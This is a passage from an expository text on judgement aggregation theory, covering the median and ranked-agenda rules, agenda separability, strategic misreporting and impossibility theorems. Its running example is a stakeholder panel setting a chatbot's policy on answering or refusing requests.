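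Under the agreed rule, answering the locksmith implies that the disputed method adds little to what is public. Answering the third request implies that the unknown person plausibly has a legitimate purpose. If both are true, the model should have answered the first request too, so the discursive dilemma arises across the three decisions taken together.

The series makes sense as a policy, though. The model answers when the panel disagrees about one condition and refuses when the panel disagrees about both. Users can learn what to expect, and identical requests get the same response.

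If the company treats each verdict as a precedent and holds the panel to what it implies, the order of the requests decides the outcome. If the second and third requests come first, the model must answer the first, against the wishes of two of the three stakeholders. If the panel has already refused the first request and answered the second, it must refuse the third, again against the wishes of two of the three. On the view that Caputo takes from Sunstein, a precedent fixes a result and the justification matters less. Later panels would then compare new cases with old ones without accepting everything the old verdicts imply, so the three verdicts could stand together.

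This reply fails when logic connects the verdicts. Pettit's party with its budget promises faces this problem if separate majorities favour lower taxes, more spending and a smaller deficit, since no budget can deliver all three. Each verdict limits the others, so voting on them one at a time is question-by-question voting again, with the same risk of contradiction.

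## The case for aggregating whole sets of answers at once

A *whole-set rule* uses every member's answers to all the questions, including the verdict, to choose a consistent judgement set for the group. A vote on only the sub-questions or only the verdict leaves out what members think of the other. With a whole-set rule, the company gets a policy along with reasons that support it, as Pettit wanted, and nobody has to decide beforehand which questions count as premises.

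Aggregating whole sets of answers means giving up independence, because the group's answer to p can depend on what members think about q and r. Dietrich and List doubt that independence is worth defending for its own sake. An expert's views on productivity and employment bear on GDP, so it is odd to insist that the group's GDP figure depend only on its members' GDP forecasts. Miller and Osherson, in *Methods for distance-based judgment aggregation*, consider it a priority to find the right way to abandon independence, since groups that treat each question separately cannot in general be sure of consistency. Many whole-set rules measure how far a candidate set of answers lies from the members' own sets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this approach came from belief merging, which studies how to combine conflicting bodies of information into a consistent one.

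### The median rule

The *median rule* selects the consistent judgement set that has the fewest total disagreements with the members' answers. To apply it, the company lists every set that the linking rule permits, counts the questions on which each set differs from each member's answers, and chooses the set with the lowest total.

| Candidate set (p, q, r) | Differences from stakeholder 1 | Differences from stakeholder 2 | Differences from stakeholder 3 | Total |
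|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes-yes-yes | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| yes-no-no | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| no-yes-no | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| no-no-no | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

For the three stakeholders, the rule excludes only no-no-no and leaves a three-way tie. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) does the same calculation the other way round, by adding up the votes in favour of each answer in a set and choosing the highest total. The set yes-yes-yes has 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 of the nine votes behind it, which is nine minus its four disagreements. (The median rule is not the same as taking the median answer to each question separately, as the panel of forecasters did. The two coincide when there is only one question.)

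Larger panels can break the tie. Suppose a share *t* of the panel holds yes-yes-yes and the rest divide equally between yes-no-no and no-yes-no. The average number of disagreements per member is 2(1 − *t*) for yes-yes-yes, 1 + *t* for yes-no-no and for no-yes-no, and 1 + 2*t* for no-no-no. When *t* is more than one third, yes-yes-yes has the lowest average, so the model answers, although a majority opposes this until *t* reaches one half. The premise-based procedure overrides the majority's verdict over a wider range of *t*, since it makes the model answer whenever *t* is above zero.

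If *t* is 0.36 and the panel has 100 members, 68 accept p, 68 accept q and 64 think the model should refuse. These three majorities are inconsistent, so the median rule overrules the smallest, which is the one for refusal. If *t* is 0.30, the majorities are 65, 65 and 70, so the model refuses and the group must reject either p or q. Because p and q are tied, the company needs a tie-break to decide which one to reject as its reason for refusing.

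### Which majorities should give way

In *Majority rule in the absence of a majority*, Nehring and Pivato (2013) call the idea behind this *supermajority efficiency*. When majorities conflict, smaller ones should yield to larger ones. More exactly, a group should not adopt a set of answers if another consistent set agrees with at least as many majorities above any given size, and with more above at least one size.

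Many rules meet this condition. A later paper, *The median rule in judgement aggregation* (Nehring and Pivato, 2018), singles out the median rule by adding three requirements. First, the efficiency condition must also hold when the group treats several problems of the same kind as one large problem. Second, small changes in the distribution of opinion must not cause abrupt changes in the result, beyond making or breaking ties. Third, if two separate panels choose the same set, the combined panel must choose it too, which is called *reinforcement*. Only the median rule satisfies the efficiency condition and all three requirements, provided that members can hold a sufficiently rich range of opinions.

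How convincing the proof is depends on the group's aim. If the group wants a compromise, each disagreement burdens a member, and it makes sense to minimise the total burden. Reinforcement also makes sense, because a set of answers that minimises the burden in each of two panels minimises it in both together. Nehring and Pivato think the case for reinforcement is weaker if the group wants the most plausible answers. One panel may be unanimous about a question on which another is almost evenly split. Combining them gives a clear but far from unanimous majority. This is different evidence from either panel's, so an observer could reasonably reach a new conclusion.

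Someone looking for the most plausible answers might therefore give large majorities extra weight. The *ranked-agenda rule* gives them priority. It goes through all the possible answers from most to least popular, accepting each one unless it contradicts those already accepted. When *t* is 0.36, it accepts p and q with 68 votes each, then skips "refuse", which has 64, because p and q already imply that the model should answer. The result switches from refusing to answering when *t* passes one third, as it does under the median rule.

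On larger agendas, the median rule and the ranked-agenda rule can disagree. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with 17 voters and five questions. A majority of 11 conflicts with two majorities of 10, so the group must overrule either the majority of 11 or both majorities of 10. The median rule overrules the majority of 11, because its margin is five votes (11 to 6) and the margins of the other two (10 to 7 each) add up to six. The ranked-agenda rule considers the majority of 11 first, so it overrules the other two. Squaring the margins before adding them would also preserve the majority of 11, because 25 is more than 9 + 9.

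The Condorcet rules do not depend on the size of majorities. The *maximum Condorcet rule* starts with the majority answer to every question and finds each consistent group of those answers that would become inconsistent if another majority answer were added. Every judgement set that contains one of these groups is a winner. The *maxcard Condorcet rule* keeps only the largest groups. In the chatbot example, the majority answers are p, q and "refuse". Any two of them are consistent, but all three together are not, so both rules return the same three-way tie whether *t* is 0.01 or 0.49.

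Lang and colleagues show that the median, ranked-agenda and Condorcet rules all adopt the majority's answers whenever those answers are consistent. They differ in how they treat unanimous answers. In the negligence case, where all three judges oppose damages, the median rule denies them and adopts one of the judges' own sets. But the median rule can also override a unanimous answer. Suppose three panel members all want a chatbot to explain how to rewire a plug. The explanation must include a warning about each of four hazards, and for each hazard every member wants a different one of three possible warnings. Answering with one warning per hazard produces 16 disagreements, because on each hazard two members miss the warning they wanted and get one they did not want. Refusing with no warnings produces 15, three about the answer and twelve about missing warnings. The median rule minimises disagreements,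 so it makes the model refuse even though all three members want it to answer.

The ranked-agenda rule cannot overturn a unanimous answer. It considers unanimous answers first, and they cannot contradict one another because each member's own answers are consistent. However, it lacks reinforcement, so two panels can agree on a set of answers that their combined membership would reject.

### Asking the same question twice

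The median rule has a more practical weakness. Suppose the company's questionnaire asks whether the model should answer and, on the next page, whether it should refuse. Each member's second reply follows from the first, but the median rule counts every disagreement about the verdict twice. The table gives the total number of disagreements for 100 people when *t* is 0.36. These figures and the thresholds below are original calculations from the rule's definition, not published results.

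| Candidate set | Verdict listed once | Verdict listed twice |
|---|---|---|
| Accept p and q, answer | 128 | 192 |
| Accept only p, refuse | 136 | 172 |
| Accept only q, refuse | 136 | 172 |
| Reject both, refuse | 172 | 208 |

The model answers when there is one verdict question but refuses when there are two, although nobody has changed their mind. The second question raises the share needed for an answer from one third to two fifths, and listing the verdict three times would raise it to three sevenths. In general, if a disagreement about the verdict counts *w* times as much as a disagreement about p or q, the model answers when *t* exceeds *w*/(2*w* + 1).

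| Weight of the verdict compared with each sub-question | Share above which the model answers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 (each sub-question listed twice) | 1/4 |
| 1 (the ordinary median rule) | 1/3 |
| 2 (the verdict listed twice) | 2/5 |
| Very large | close to 1/2 |

The top row matches the premise-based procedure and the bottom row the verdict-based one. Nehring and Pivato describe the same range in their weighted version of the median rule, where the two procedures are the opposite extremes. They think equal weights on premises and conclusions would be "quite arbitrary". Under the median rule, the company's choice between the two procedures therefore becomes a choice of weights. Even if the company never discusses weights, it sets them when it writes its questionnaire. Exact duplicates are easy to delete, but a long survey will also contain questions that partly overlap, and someone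 has to decide how much each should count.

Duddy and Piggins (2012), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object to how the median rule counts disagreements. If two people both accept p, disagreeing about q implies disagreeing about r, so counting both looks like double counting. They propose counting the steps between judgement sets instead. Two sets are one step apart if no third set contains everything they agree on. Stakeholder 1's set is then one step from each of the others, while stakeholders 2 and 3 are two steps apart.

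Restating the verdict leaves these distances unchanged, but in the chatbot example minimising them gives the same verdict as the premise-based procedure. The average distance is 1 − *t* from yes-yes-yes and 1 from either of the sets that accept only one condition, so the model answers even if 99 per cent of the panel would refuse. The step-counting rule can also reject a consistent majority view. In an example by Lang and colleagues, 11 people answer six questions and the majority answers are consistent, but all possible sets are one step apart. The rule therefore picks the most common set, which only three of the 11 hold.

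Asking a question twice does not affect the ranked-agenda rule, because the number of people who support each answer stays the same. Other equivalent changes to the agenda can affect it. Suppose the company replaces q with "do p and q have the same answer?" When *t* is 0.36, 68 people accept p, 64 say no to the new question and 64 want a refusal. These answers are consistent, so the ranked-agenda rule adopts them and the model refuses, whereas it answered under the original agenda. The median and Condorcet rules also adopt these answers.

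### Keeping unrelated questions apart

Giving up independence makes sense for linked questions, but it could let a member's opinion on one topic affect the group's decision on an unrelated one. Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic (2016), in *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation*, give the example of people labelling photographs. Whether one photo shows Paris depends on whether the Eiffel Tower or the Arc de Triomphe is in it, and whether another shows Rome depends on different landmarks. People's labels for the second photo should not affect the group's decision about the first.

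*Agenda separability* requires this. Two parts of an agenda are independent if every consistent set of answers to one can be combined with every consistent set of answers to the other. A rule is separable if applying it to each part and joining the results always gives the same outcome as applying it to the whole agenda. (Composition consistency also compares deciding in parts with deciding all at once, but it concerns similar options, not unrelated questions.)

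One rule that fails the test minimises the largest number of disagreements that any single member has with the group. It might appeal to a company that wants nobody to lose badly. Suppose the company also asks the three stakeholders whether the chatbot should have a friendly tone, and stakeholders 1 and 2 say yes while stakeholder 3 says no. On the lock questions alone, the rule leaves the stakeholders' three sets of answers tied, since each differs from some member's on two questions. On tone alone, yes and no are also tied. When the company asks everything together, the only winner combines a friendly tone with stakeholder 3's answers about locks, because any other combination would leave someone with at least three disagreements. Stakeholder 3 in effect gets their way on locks as compensation for losing on tone. That may be a fair bargain, but it is hard to defend as a judgement about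 whether a requester has a legitimate purpose.

The stricter version, *overlapping agenda separability*, allows the two parts to share questions. Answers to the two parts must be consistent together whenever they agree on the shared questions. If the rule also gives the same answers to the shared questions in both parts, the combined results must match the outcome for the whole agenda.

| Rule | Always keeps unanimous answers | Agenda separability | Overlapping version |
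|---|---|---|---|
| Median | no | yes | no |
| Ranked-agenda | yes | yes | yes |
| Maximum Condorcet | in at least one winning set | yes | yes |
| Maxcard Condorcet | no | yes | no |
| Step-counting distance | no | yes | no |
| Smallest largest disagreement | no | no | no |

In the counterexample for the median rule, two claims, p and s, each depend on the same two other claims, q and r. Three people vote on these four claims and on whether p and s imply q and r. Majorities accept p, s and all the implications, but reject q and r. If the group considers p and its implications alone, it can restore consistency by overruling only the majority for p, whereas accepting q and r would overrule two majorities. The same is true of s. When the group considers everything together, rejecting both p and s overrules two majorities, and so does accepting both q and r. The median rule therefore produces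 a tie, although it rejected q and r when each part was considered separately.

This failure is less troubling than the one about tone. Accepting q and r would save two claims at once, and it seems reasonable for a rule to reflect that. If lock requests and alarm requests both depended on the same facts about what is public, a company that reviewed them separately would miss the connection.

Neither kind of separability prevents the problem with duplicate questions. Ordinary separability does not apply, because a verdict and its restatement are not independent. The overlapping version would split the agenda into two parts, one containing p, q and r and the other containing r and its restatement. When *t* is 0.36, the median rule answers yes to r in one part and no in the other, so the condition about shared questions fails and this version does not apply either.

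### Misreporting

Under a separable rule, a stakeholder cannot change the policy on locks by misreporting a view about tone. Lang and colleagues call this a weak form of strategy-proofness, and it is weak because it offers no protection within a set of linked questions. (Even this protection can disappear if the group breaks ties between whole sets in a way that connects unrelated parts.)

Dietrich and List prove that the gap is unavoidable. They call a rule manipulable if a member can ever change the group's answer to some question to match her own by misreporting her opinions. Any rule that accepts every combination of consistent opinions and is never manipulable must decide question by question. The median and ranked-agenda rules do not, so a member can sometimes gain by misreporting. Stakeholder 2 can do so with the same false vote that worked under the premise-based procedure. If she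 rejects p as well as q, the majority answers become no, yes and no. Because these answers are consistent, both rules adopt them, and the model refuses.

In the 100-person panel with *t* at 0.36, 32 people accept p and reject q. The median rule would make the model answer, but if only five of those 32 falsely reject p, it makes the model refuse. Under the premise-based procedure, 19 of them would have to do so, because they would need to eliminate the majority for p, not just make it smaller than the majority for refusal. When majorities are close in size, a rule that responds to their size gives a small faction more chances to influence the outcome.

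### The work of finding the winner

Anyone can find the median set by hand when there are three questions, but 60 independent yes/no sub-questions give more than a billion billion consistent sets to compare. Endriss, Grandi and Porello (2012), in *Complexity of Judgment Aggregation*, studied how hard such calculations are in the worst case. Majority voting on each question and the form of the premise-based procedure they studied are both easy, in that the work grows at most as a fixed power of the problem's size.

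The median rule is harder to compute. Endriss and colleagues show that finding the median outcome is "complete for parallel access to NP", where NP is the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check once found. This means it is as hard as any problem that a computer could solve quickly if it could submit a batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. No known method is fast on every agenda, and none exists if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe.

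They also ask how hard it is for a member to work out whether a false report would help her. For the premise-based procedure this is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in NP. They warn against relying on this difficulty as a safeguard, because a problem that is hard in the worst case can be easy in most cases that arise. Stakeholder 2, for example, can work out by hand that she should reject p. Checking in advance whether an agenda could ever produce contradictory majorities is, in general, harder still.

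De Haan (2018), in *Hunting for Tractable Languages for Judgment Aggregation*, finds that the other whole-set rules he considers are all at least as hard to compute as the median rule, and looks for restricted ways of writing questions that would make the outcome quick to compute. *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation* (2021) reports similar difficulties for rules designed to treat members equally well. It uses answer-set programming, in which the user describes the conditions a solution must meet and general-purpose software searches for one.

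Separability can greatly reduce this work. If the 60 sub-questions fall into 15 unrelated groups of four, the company can apply a separable rule to each group separately. Each group has 16 possible combinations of answers, so the company needs to compare only 240 in all. Lang and colleagues show that the work then grows exponentially with the size of the largest group rather than the size of the whole agenda. A survey about locks, medical advice and tone might divide in this way. A panel that ranks three or more policies cannot reduce its work this way, because it cannot split the comparisons between them into smaller independent parts, even overlapping ones.

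## Why separate votes cannot always fit together

List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* that no procedure for voting on linked questions separately always works if it treats all members alike and all claims alike. Majority voting is one such procedure, and its answers can contradict one another. A company that still wants to keep its questions separate might do better with a higher threshold, or a different threshold for each question.

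### The theorem with three stakeholders

List and Pettit require the procedure to handle every combination of consistent opinions and to give the group consistent and complete answers. Answers are complete if the group accepts either a claim or its denial on each question. They also require two forms of equal treatment. Under *anonymity*, only the number of supporters matters, not who they are. Under *systematicity*, the group's view of a claim depends only on the votes on that claim, and the same pattern of votes gives the same result for every claim.

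Each of the claims p, q and not-r (that the model should refuse) has the support of two of the three stakeholders. Under anonymity, it does not matter which two support a claim, so systematicity requires the group to accept all three claims or none. If the group accepts all three, it holds that the purpose is legitimate, that the answer adds little to what is public and that the model should refuse, which breaks the rule. If it accepts none, completeness commits it to holding that the purpose is not legitimate, that the answer adds a lot and that the model should answer, which also breaks the rule.

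The argument works for groups of any size above one. In an even-sized group, half the members could accept p and half reject it. The claim and its denial would then have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither. For an odd-sized group of more than three, we can start with the three stakeholders and add people in pairs, one who accepts p, q and r and one who rejects all three. Each pair adds one supporter each to p, q and not-r, so the three claims always have equal support.

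### Which agendas cause trouble

Grandi proves that majority voting on linked questions is always consistent exactly when the rule linking them is equivalent to a list of conditions that each involve at most two questions. The chatbot rule amounts to three conditions: if r then p, if r then q, and if p and q then r. Only the last involves three questions. If the company dropped it, p and q would be necessary for an answer but no longer enough, and majority voting could never break the rule. Any two majorities share a member, so the majority answers to any two questions match the answers of at least one person, and that person's answers satisfy the remaining conditions. Without the third condition, the majority row in the stakeholders' table would be acceptable, because the rule would allow the model to refuse for some further reason.

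*Arrow's theorem in judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2005) identifies the features of an agenda that matter for procedures other than majority voting. As in Dietrich and Mongin's theorem about premises, these features involve minimal contradictions and chains of entailments. The table applies these tests to the chatbot rule, the German parliament's choice between Bonn and Berlin, and the ranking of three options. The last row shows which procedures remain if the group decides each question separately, always answers consistently and follows its members when they are unanimous.

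| | Chatbot rule | Bonn or Berlin | Ranking three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some minimal contradiction has at least three claims | yes | yes | yes |
| Some minimal contradiction becomes consistent if an even number of its claims are reversed | yes | no | yes |
| A chain of entailments leads from every claim to every other | no | yes | yes |
| Procedures that remain | unanimity within a fixed group | odd-number rule within a fixed group | dictatorship |

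Dietrich and List prove that if an agenda has the first two features, every systematic procedure with consistent and complete answers either copies one person's answers or reverses all of that person's answers. This strengthens List and Pettit's theorem, because it shows that the company can't avoid the problem by giving some members more votes than others.

If an agenda has all three features, any procedure that decides each question separately and respects unanimity is a dictatorship, even if it doesn't treat every claim alike. Arrow's theorem, for voters whose rankings have no ties, is a special case in which each question is whether one option is better than another. The mathematicians Elad Dokow and Ron Holzman proved the same result independently. They also showed that, for groups of three or more, a finite agenda without these features always allows some procedure that is not a dictatorship.

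Like the negligence case, the chatbot agenda lacks the third feature. Given q, accepting p leads to accepting r, but no chain of such steps leads from denying one claim to accepting another.

The middle column allows a stranger procedure. Suppose three members of parliament vote on whether parliament should sit in Berlin rather than Bonn, whether the government should, and whether the two should share a city. The group says yes to a question if one or all three members say yes, and no otherwise. Every consistent set of answers has either one yes or three. The three members together therefore cast an odd number of yeses, so the group also says yes to one question or all three, and its answers are consistent. But nobody would want to use this rule, because a second vote for Berlin would switch the group's choice from Berlin to Bonn. Nehring and his fellow economist Clemens Puppe rule it out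 by requiring *monotonicity*, under which extra support for a claim never makes the group drop it. With that requirement, the chains of entailments alone are enough to produce a dictator.

### A different rule for each question

Systematicity is a strong demand, since a company could have good reasons to set one threshold for a legitimate purpose and another for the verdict. *Generalized polymorphisms* (2023) calls it natural to let the rule vary from question to question. (The title is the mathematical term for separate rules whose answers always fit together.) Suppose the company decides p and q by majority but accepts r whenever at least a third of the panel does. With the three stakeholders' votes, these rules give a consistent policy of answering. They fail if stakeholder 1 still accepts everything while the other two reject everything, because one vote is too few for p and q but enough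 for r.

No other choice of thresholds avoids this problem, apart from requiring unanimity on every question or fixing the verdict in advance. To see why, write x for the list of members' votes on p and y for their votes on q, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A member accepts r exactly when she accepts both, so the votes on r are x ∧ y, taken member by member. Let f, g and h be the rules for p, q and r. The group's answers always fit together if and only if

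h(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ g(y) for all x and y.

Let **1** stand for a unanimous yes. Setting y to **1** gives h(x) = f(x) ∧ g(**1**), and setting x to **1** gives h(y) = f(**1**) ∧ g(y).

Suppose first that g(**1**) = 0, so the group rejects q even when everyone accepts it. Then h is always 0, and the group never accepts r, whatever the votes. To stay consistent, it must also always reject p or always reject q, because otherwise some votes would make it accept both. The same follows if f(**1**) = 0.

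Otherwise f(**1**) and g(**1**) are both 1, and the two equations reduce to h = f and h = g. All three questions must therefore use the same rule, which satisfies f(x ∧ y) = f(x) ∧ f(y). A set of members is decisive if the group accepts a claim when everyone in the set accepts it and everyone else rejects it. By the equation, the overlap of two decisive sets is also decisive, so the overlap of all the decisive sets is the smallest one, S. Adding members to a decisive set leaves it decisive. If everyone who votes yes in x also votes yes in y, then x ∧ y = x, so f(x) = f(x) ∧ f(y), and f(y) must be 1 whenever f(x) is. The group therefore accepts a claim exactly when every member of S does.

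Theorists call this rule an *oligarchy*. If S has one member, that person is a dictator, and if S is empty, the group accepts everything. *Approximate Judgement Aggregation* (Nehama, 2018) states the same result for three separate rules. If the company treats its members equally, S must contain everyone or no one, so unanimity is the only remaining rule that lets votes affect the verdict.

Under unanimity, the group of three stakeholders rejects p, q and r. These answers are consistent, but two of the three people accept p, and two accept q. On a panel of a thousand, one objection would make the group deny that a purpose is legitimate. List and Pettit's theorem excludes unanimity because it treats a claim and its denial differently, requiring every vote to accept the claim but only one to deny it. A company might want such a veto for requests about weapons. Its published rejection of p would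 then mean only that at least one person objected.

Rewording the questions does not help. If the company asked whether the answer adds a lot to what is public, the group would have to say yes whenever at least one member of S did, which is the same rule applied to the opposite claim. In *Approximate Polymorphisms*, Chase, Filmus and colleagues (2021) list every solution for a verdict that depends on any number of yes/no sub-questions. They credit the classification mainly to Dokow and Holzman. Apart from dictators, reversed dictators and verdicts fixed in advance, solutions exist only when the verdict depends on a single sub-question, requires all of certain conditions, requires at least one of them, or depends on whether the number that hold is odd or even. If the chatbot should answer when at least two of three conditions hold, unanimity fails because each member could accept a different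 pair of conditions, so that everyone favours answering but the group rejects all three conditions.

*Triviality of promise polymorphisms* (2026) traces this kind of problem to the logician Emil Post, who classified all the solutions for yes/no questions that share a single rule. The paper is part of a continuing effort to find which agendas allow only trivial solutions when the questions have more than two possible answers, or infinitely many.

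### Agreement most of the time

A company might tolerate an occasional contradiction if that let it use a better rule. To measure how often contradictions occur, most of this research assumes that members form their opinions independently and that every permitted set of answers is equally likely. For the chatbot agenda, this means that on average half the members accept p, half accept q and a quarter accept both.

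With three members there are 64 equally likely combinations of opinions, and majority voting contradicts itself in six of them, one for each way of assigning the stakeholders' three sets of answers to three people. Contradictions are more common in larger panels. A majority for r becomes very unlikely, but p and q still both pass about a quarter of the time, so about a quarter of cases end in contradiction. Chase and colleagues calculate that with majority votes on p and q and the best separate threshold for r, a large panel's answers fit together about 81.5 per cent of the time. A rule that does better must favour one answer or depend noticeably on a few members.

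Nehama showed that any rule that nearly satisfies both consistency and independence is close to one that satisfies both exactly. But this guarantee weakens as the panel grows. In *AND Testing and Robust Judgement Aggregation*, Filmus, Lifshitz and colleagues (2019) put the distance in his result at roughly the cube root of the product of the number of voters and the error rate. With a thousand voters and an error rate of one in a thousand, this is about 1, the largest possible distance, so the result guarantees nothing.

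Filmus and colleagues removed the dependence on the number of voters. They show that if a rule's answers fit together often enough, the rule gives nearly the same results as an oligarchy or almost always gives the same answer regardless of the votes. Their method also covers different rules for p, q and r. For rules under which extra support never hurts a claim, they reach the same conclusion from a weaker requirement. The group must rarely accept r without accepting both p and q. When it accepts both, it need only accept r in a roughly constant share of cases, whatever the votes on p.

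For a large panel that treats its members equally, this means giving the same answer almost every time. Such a rule cannot closely follow a small oligarchy, because it cannot single out those members. A rule that requires everyone to agree does treat members equally, but on a panel of twenty it accepts p only about once in a million times under these assumptions.

Some rules nearly always work because they treat questions differently according to the number of yes votes. Suppose the company asks whether the model should refuse, which three quarters of the members support on average, compared with half for p and half for q. On a large panel, the number of yes votes then nearly always shows whether the question is about refusal. If fewer than 60 per cent of the panel say yes, a rule can accept a claim only when members 1 and 2 both accept it, and if more say yes, it can accept the claim when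 either of them does. This single rule nearly always acts as an oligarchy's rule for p and q and as the reverse rule for refusal.

Alekseev and Filmus (2025), in *Approximate Polymorphisms of Predicates*, prove that on every yes/no agenda, rules that decide each question separately and nearly always give consistent answers are close to separate rules that always do. This holds even if some opinions are more likely than others, as long as every permitted set of answers has some chance of occurring. But as the rules are required to be closer, the error rate their general proof allows shrinks too quickly to give a company a usable figure. *Classification aggregation* (2026) extends the approach to groups that sort objects into categories. It also mentions work on the opposite compromise, in which the answers are always consistent but the group decides each question only approximately independently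 of the others.

Despite these results, majority voting can still give answers that almost always fit together. Suppose each member accepts p with a probability of 80 per cent and, independently, q with the same probability. About 64 per cent of members then accept both, so a large panel almost always accepts p, q and r. This is compatible with the theorem, because the rule almost always gives the answer yes when opinions are like these. At 60 per cent, only 36 per cent accept both, so a large panel almost always contradicts itself by accepting p and q but rejecting r. When support for p and q is equal and independent, large panels are prone to this contradiction if that support is between 50 and about 71 per cent.

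When a company asks a panel about many kinds of request, opinion is spread differently on each one. Majority voting can give the company varied and consistent policies if few requests fall in the range where contradictions are likely. Nehama calls the assumption of equally likely opinions "certainly unrealistic" but defends it as a baseline. The theorems show that no rule that decides each sub-question separately is reliable for every possible set of opinions. How often contradictions would arise on a real panel depends on its members' opinions, which the company would have to measure.

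### Many-valued answers and manipulation

In the 2026 paper that describes the panel forecasting GDP, Dietrich and List give a similar impossibility theorem for questions with any number of possible answers. The theorem uses six conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A rule that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | The rule works for every combination of consistent judgement sets | A rule that applies only when members' opinions follow a certain pattern |
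| Collective rationality | The group's answers are always consistent | Separate medians |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if members swap their answers | Dictatorship |
| Pairwise neutrality | If the group splits between two judgement sets, a camp that would win with one would also win with the other | Taking the highest estimate on each question |
| Issuewise independence | The group's answer to a question depends only on members' answers to it | Choosing the most common complete judgement set |
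| Reinforcement monotonicity | If a member switches to the group's judgement set, the group keeps it | Separate averages |

Separate averages fail the last condition because a member who changes her estimate to match the average can shift the average. If half a panel estimates 10 and the other half 20, the average is 15. If one of the members who said 10 then changes her estimate to 15, the average rises above 15.

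In their first theorem, Dietrich and List prove that no rule meets all six conditions if the agenda has a minimal contradiction involving more than two questions. The GDP agenda has one, because a productivity of 100,000 euros per worker, 30 million workers and a GDP of 2,000 billion euros cannot all be right, although any two could be. The theorem also applies to the two unusual procedures for yes/no questions. Unanimity fails pairwise neutrality, since a lone member can impose a no but not a yes. The odd-number rule for Bonn and Berlin fails reinforcement monotonicity.

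Independence and monotonicity may look like optional extras, but the second theorem explains why a group might want them. If a rule accepts all consistent opinions and is never manipulable, it must satisfy reinforcement monotonicity as well as decide question by question. (For numerical answers, a rule counts as manipulable if a member can move the group's answer closer to her own by misreporting, even if the two still differ.)

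Without independence, the group's answer to a yes/no question p can change even though nobody changes their own answer to p. If the members switch from their old opinions to their new ones one at a time, at some step one member's switch reverses the group's answer to p, although her own answer to p stays the same. The group must therefore disagree with her on p either before or after that step. If her honest opinions are the ones that lead to disagreement, she can get the answer she wants on p by reporting her other set of opinions instead.

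Monotonicity matters for a similar reason. Suppose the group says yes to p, but would change to no if one member switched her vote from no to yes. If that member believes the answer is no, she could get her way by voting yes.

For numerical answers, the two conditions are necessary but not quite enough. The group's figure must also stay the same when a member's estimate moves closer to it. If a member who agreed with the group changes her estimate, the group's figure must not move past her new one. Medians taken separately on each question meet all these conditions, but they can still contradict one another.

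The third theorem combines the first two. On any agenda with a minimal contradiction involving more than two questions, every rule that satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality is manipulable. Dietrich and List add that members may not always manipulate when they can. Whether they do depends on how much they know about the others' judgements, and on whether they care about being truthful as well as about the outcome. On the chatbot panel, stakeholder 2 can safely reject p under the premise-based procedure without knowing anyone else's vote, so keeping votes secret from the other members does little to prevent manipulation.

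### Leaving some questions undecided

One way to avoid contradictions is to give up completeness. The group could accept a claim only if more than two thirds of its members do, and take no position if neither the claim nor its denial gets that much support. On the chatbot agenda, this never produces a contradiction. By the same counting as for Nehring's higher thresholds, if any three claims pass, at least one member accepts all three, so they must be consistent. With more conditions, the threshold must be higher. In the negligence case, three conditions and a denial of damages form a contradiction of four claims, so a claim would need support from more than three quarters of the members.

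This rule often leaves the most important questions undecided. The three stakeholders would decide nothing, because p, q and not-r each have exactly two thirds support, which is not enough. The model must still answer or refuse each request, so the company needs a default, and that default determines what happens in the disputed cases.

The group may also fail to accept what its answers imply. In the 100-person panel where 68 people accept p, 68 accept q and 64 want a refusal, the group accepts p and q but takes no position on r. If the company requires the group to accept whatever follows from its other answers, the group must accept r exactly when it accepts both p and q. This gives the same equation as for three separate rules, except that 0 now means the group does not accept a claim. The same derivation then leads to unanimity, even though the group no longer has to answer every question.

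### Panels that line up

Another way to avoid contradictions is to give up universality and assume that people's opinions follow a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that majority answers are consistent under *unidimensional alignment*. This means that the members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side of all those who say no. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle agrees with the majority on every question. The majority answers are therefore the same as that person's judgement set, so they must be consistent.

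Suppose a permissive stakeholder accepts p, q and r, a moderate one accepts only p, and a strict one rejects all three. They line up in that order, and majority voting gives the moderate's answers. The original three stakeholders cannot line up. Stakeholder 1 is the only one who accepts r, so stakeholder 1 must be at one end. The vote on p puts stakeholder 2 next to stakeholder 1, but the vote on q puts stakeholder 3 in that same place.

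On the chatbot agenda, a panel can line up exactly when at least one of the stakeholders' three sets of answers has no supporters. A small committee might meet this condition, but among a thousand users each set will almost certainly have a supporter. The company can still get consistent majority answers from a panel that does not line up, for example if 98 people accept everything, one accepts only p and another accepts only q.

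Dietrich and List describe a stricter pattern for numerical answers, called *comonotonicity*. For any two members, one must give answers at least as high as the other's on every question. Separate medians are then consistent, because the same member gives the middle answer to every question. The GDP panel does not fit this pattern, since expert 1 forecasts higher productivity than expert 2 but fewer workers. It might fit if the experts differed only in their optimism about the whole economy. A company can check for either pattern after collecting the answers, but it needs another procedure ready in case neither appears.

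### Giving up separate voting

The remaining condition is independence, which Dietrich and List consider one of the two most contestable. The premise-based procedure drops it only for the verdict, while whole-set rules can drop it for every question. Either choice creates opportunities for manipulation.

Nehama offers several reasons for keeping independence anyway. A group may decide its questions at different meetings, send different representatives to each, or have to choose a voting method before it knows which questions will come up. Separate rules are also easy to explain and calculate, and the law may require that a changed opinion on one question not affect the answer to another.

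Some of these reasons apply to a company that publishes its policies gradually. Suppose it announces in January that a way of opening locks is already public knowledge, and asks its panel in March whether the model should answer a request about it. With a whole-set rule, the March votes could overturn the January announcement even though nobody had changed their mind about it. The premise-based procedure would keep the January answer and derive the March verdict from it and the panel's answer on the requester's purpose.

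## What composition consistency requires and which voting rules satisfy it

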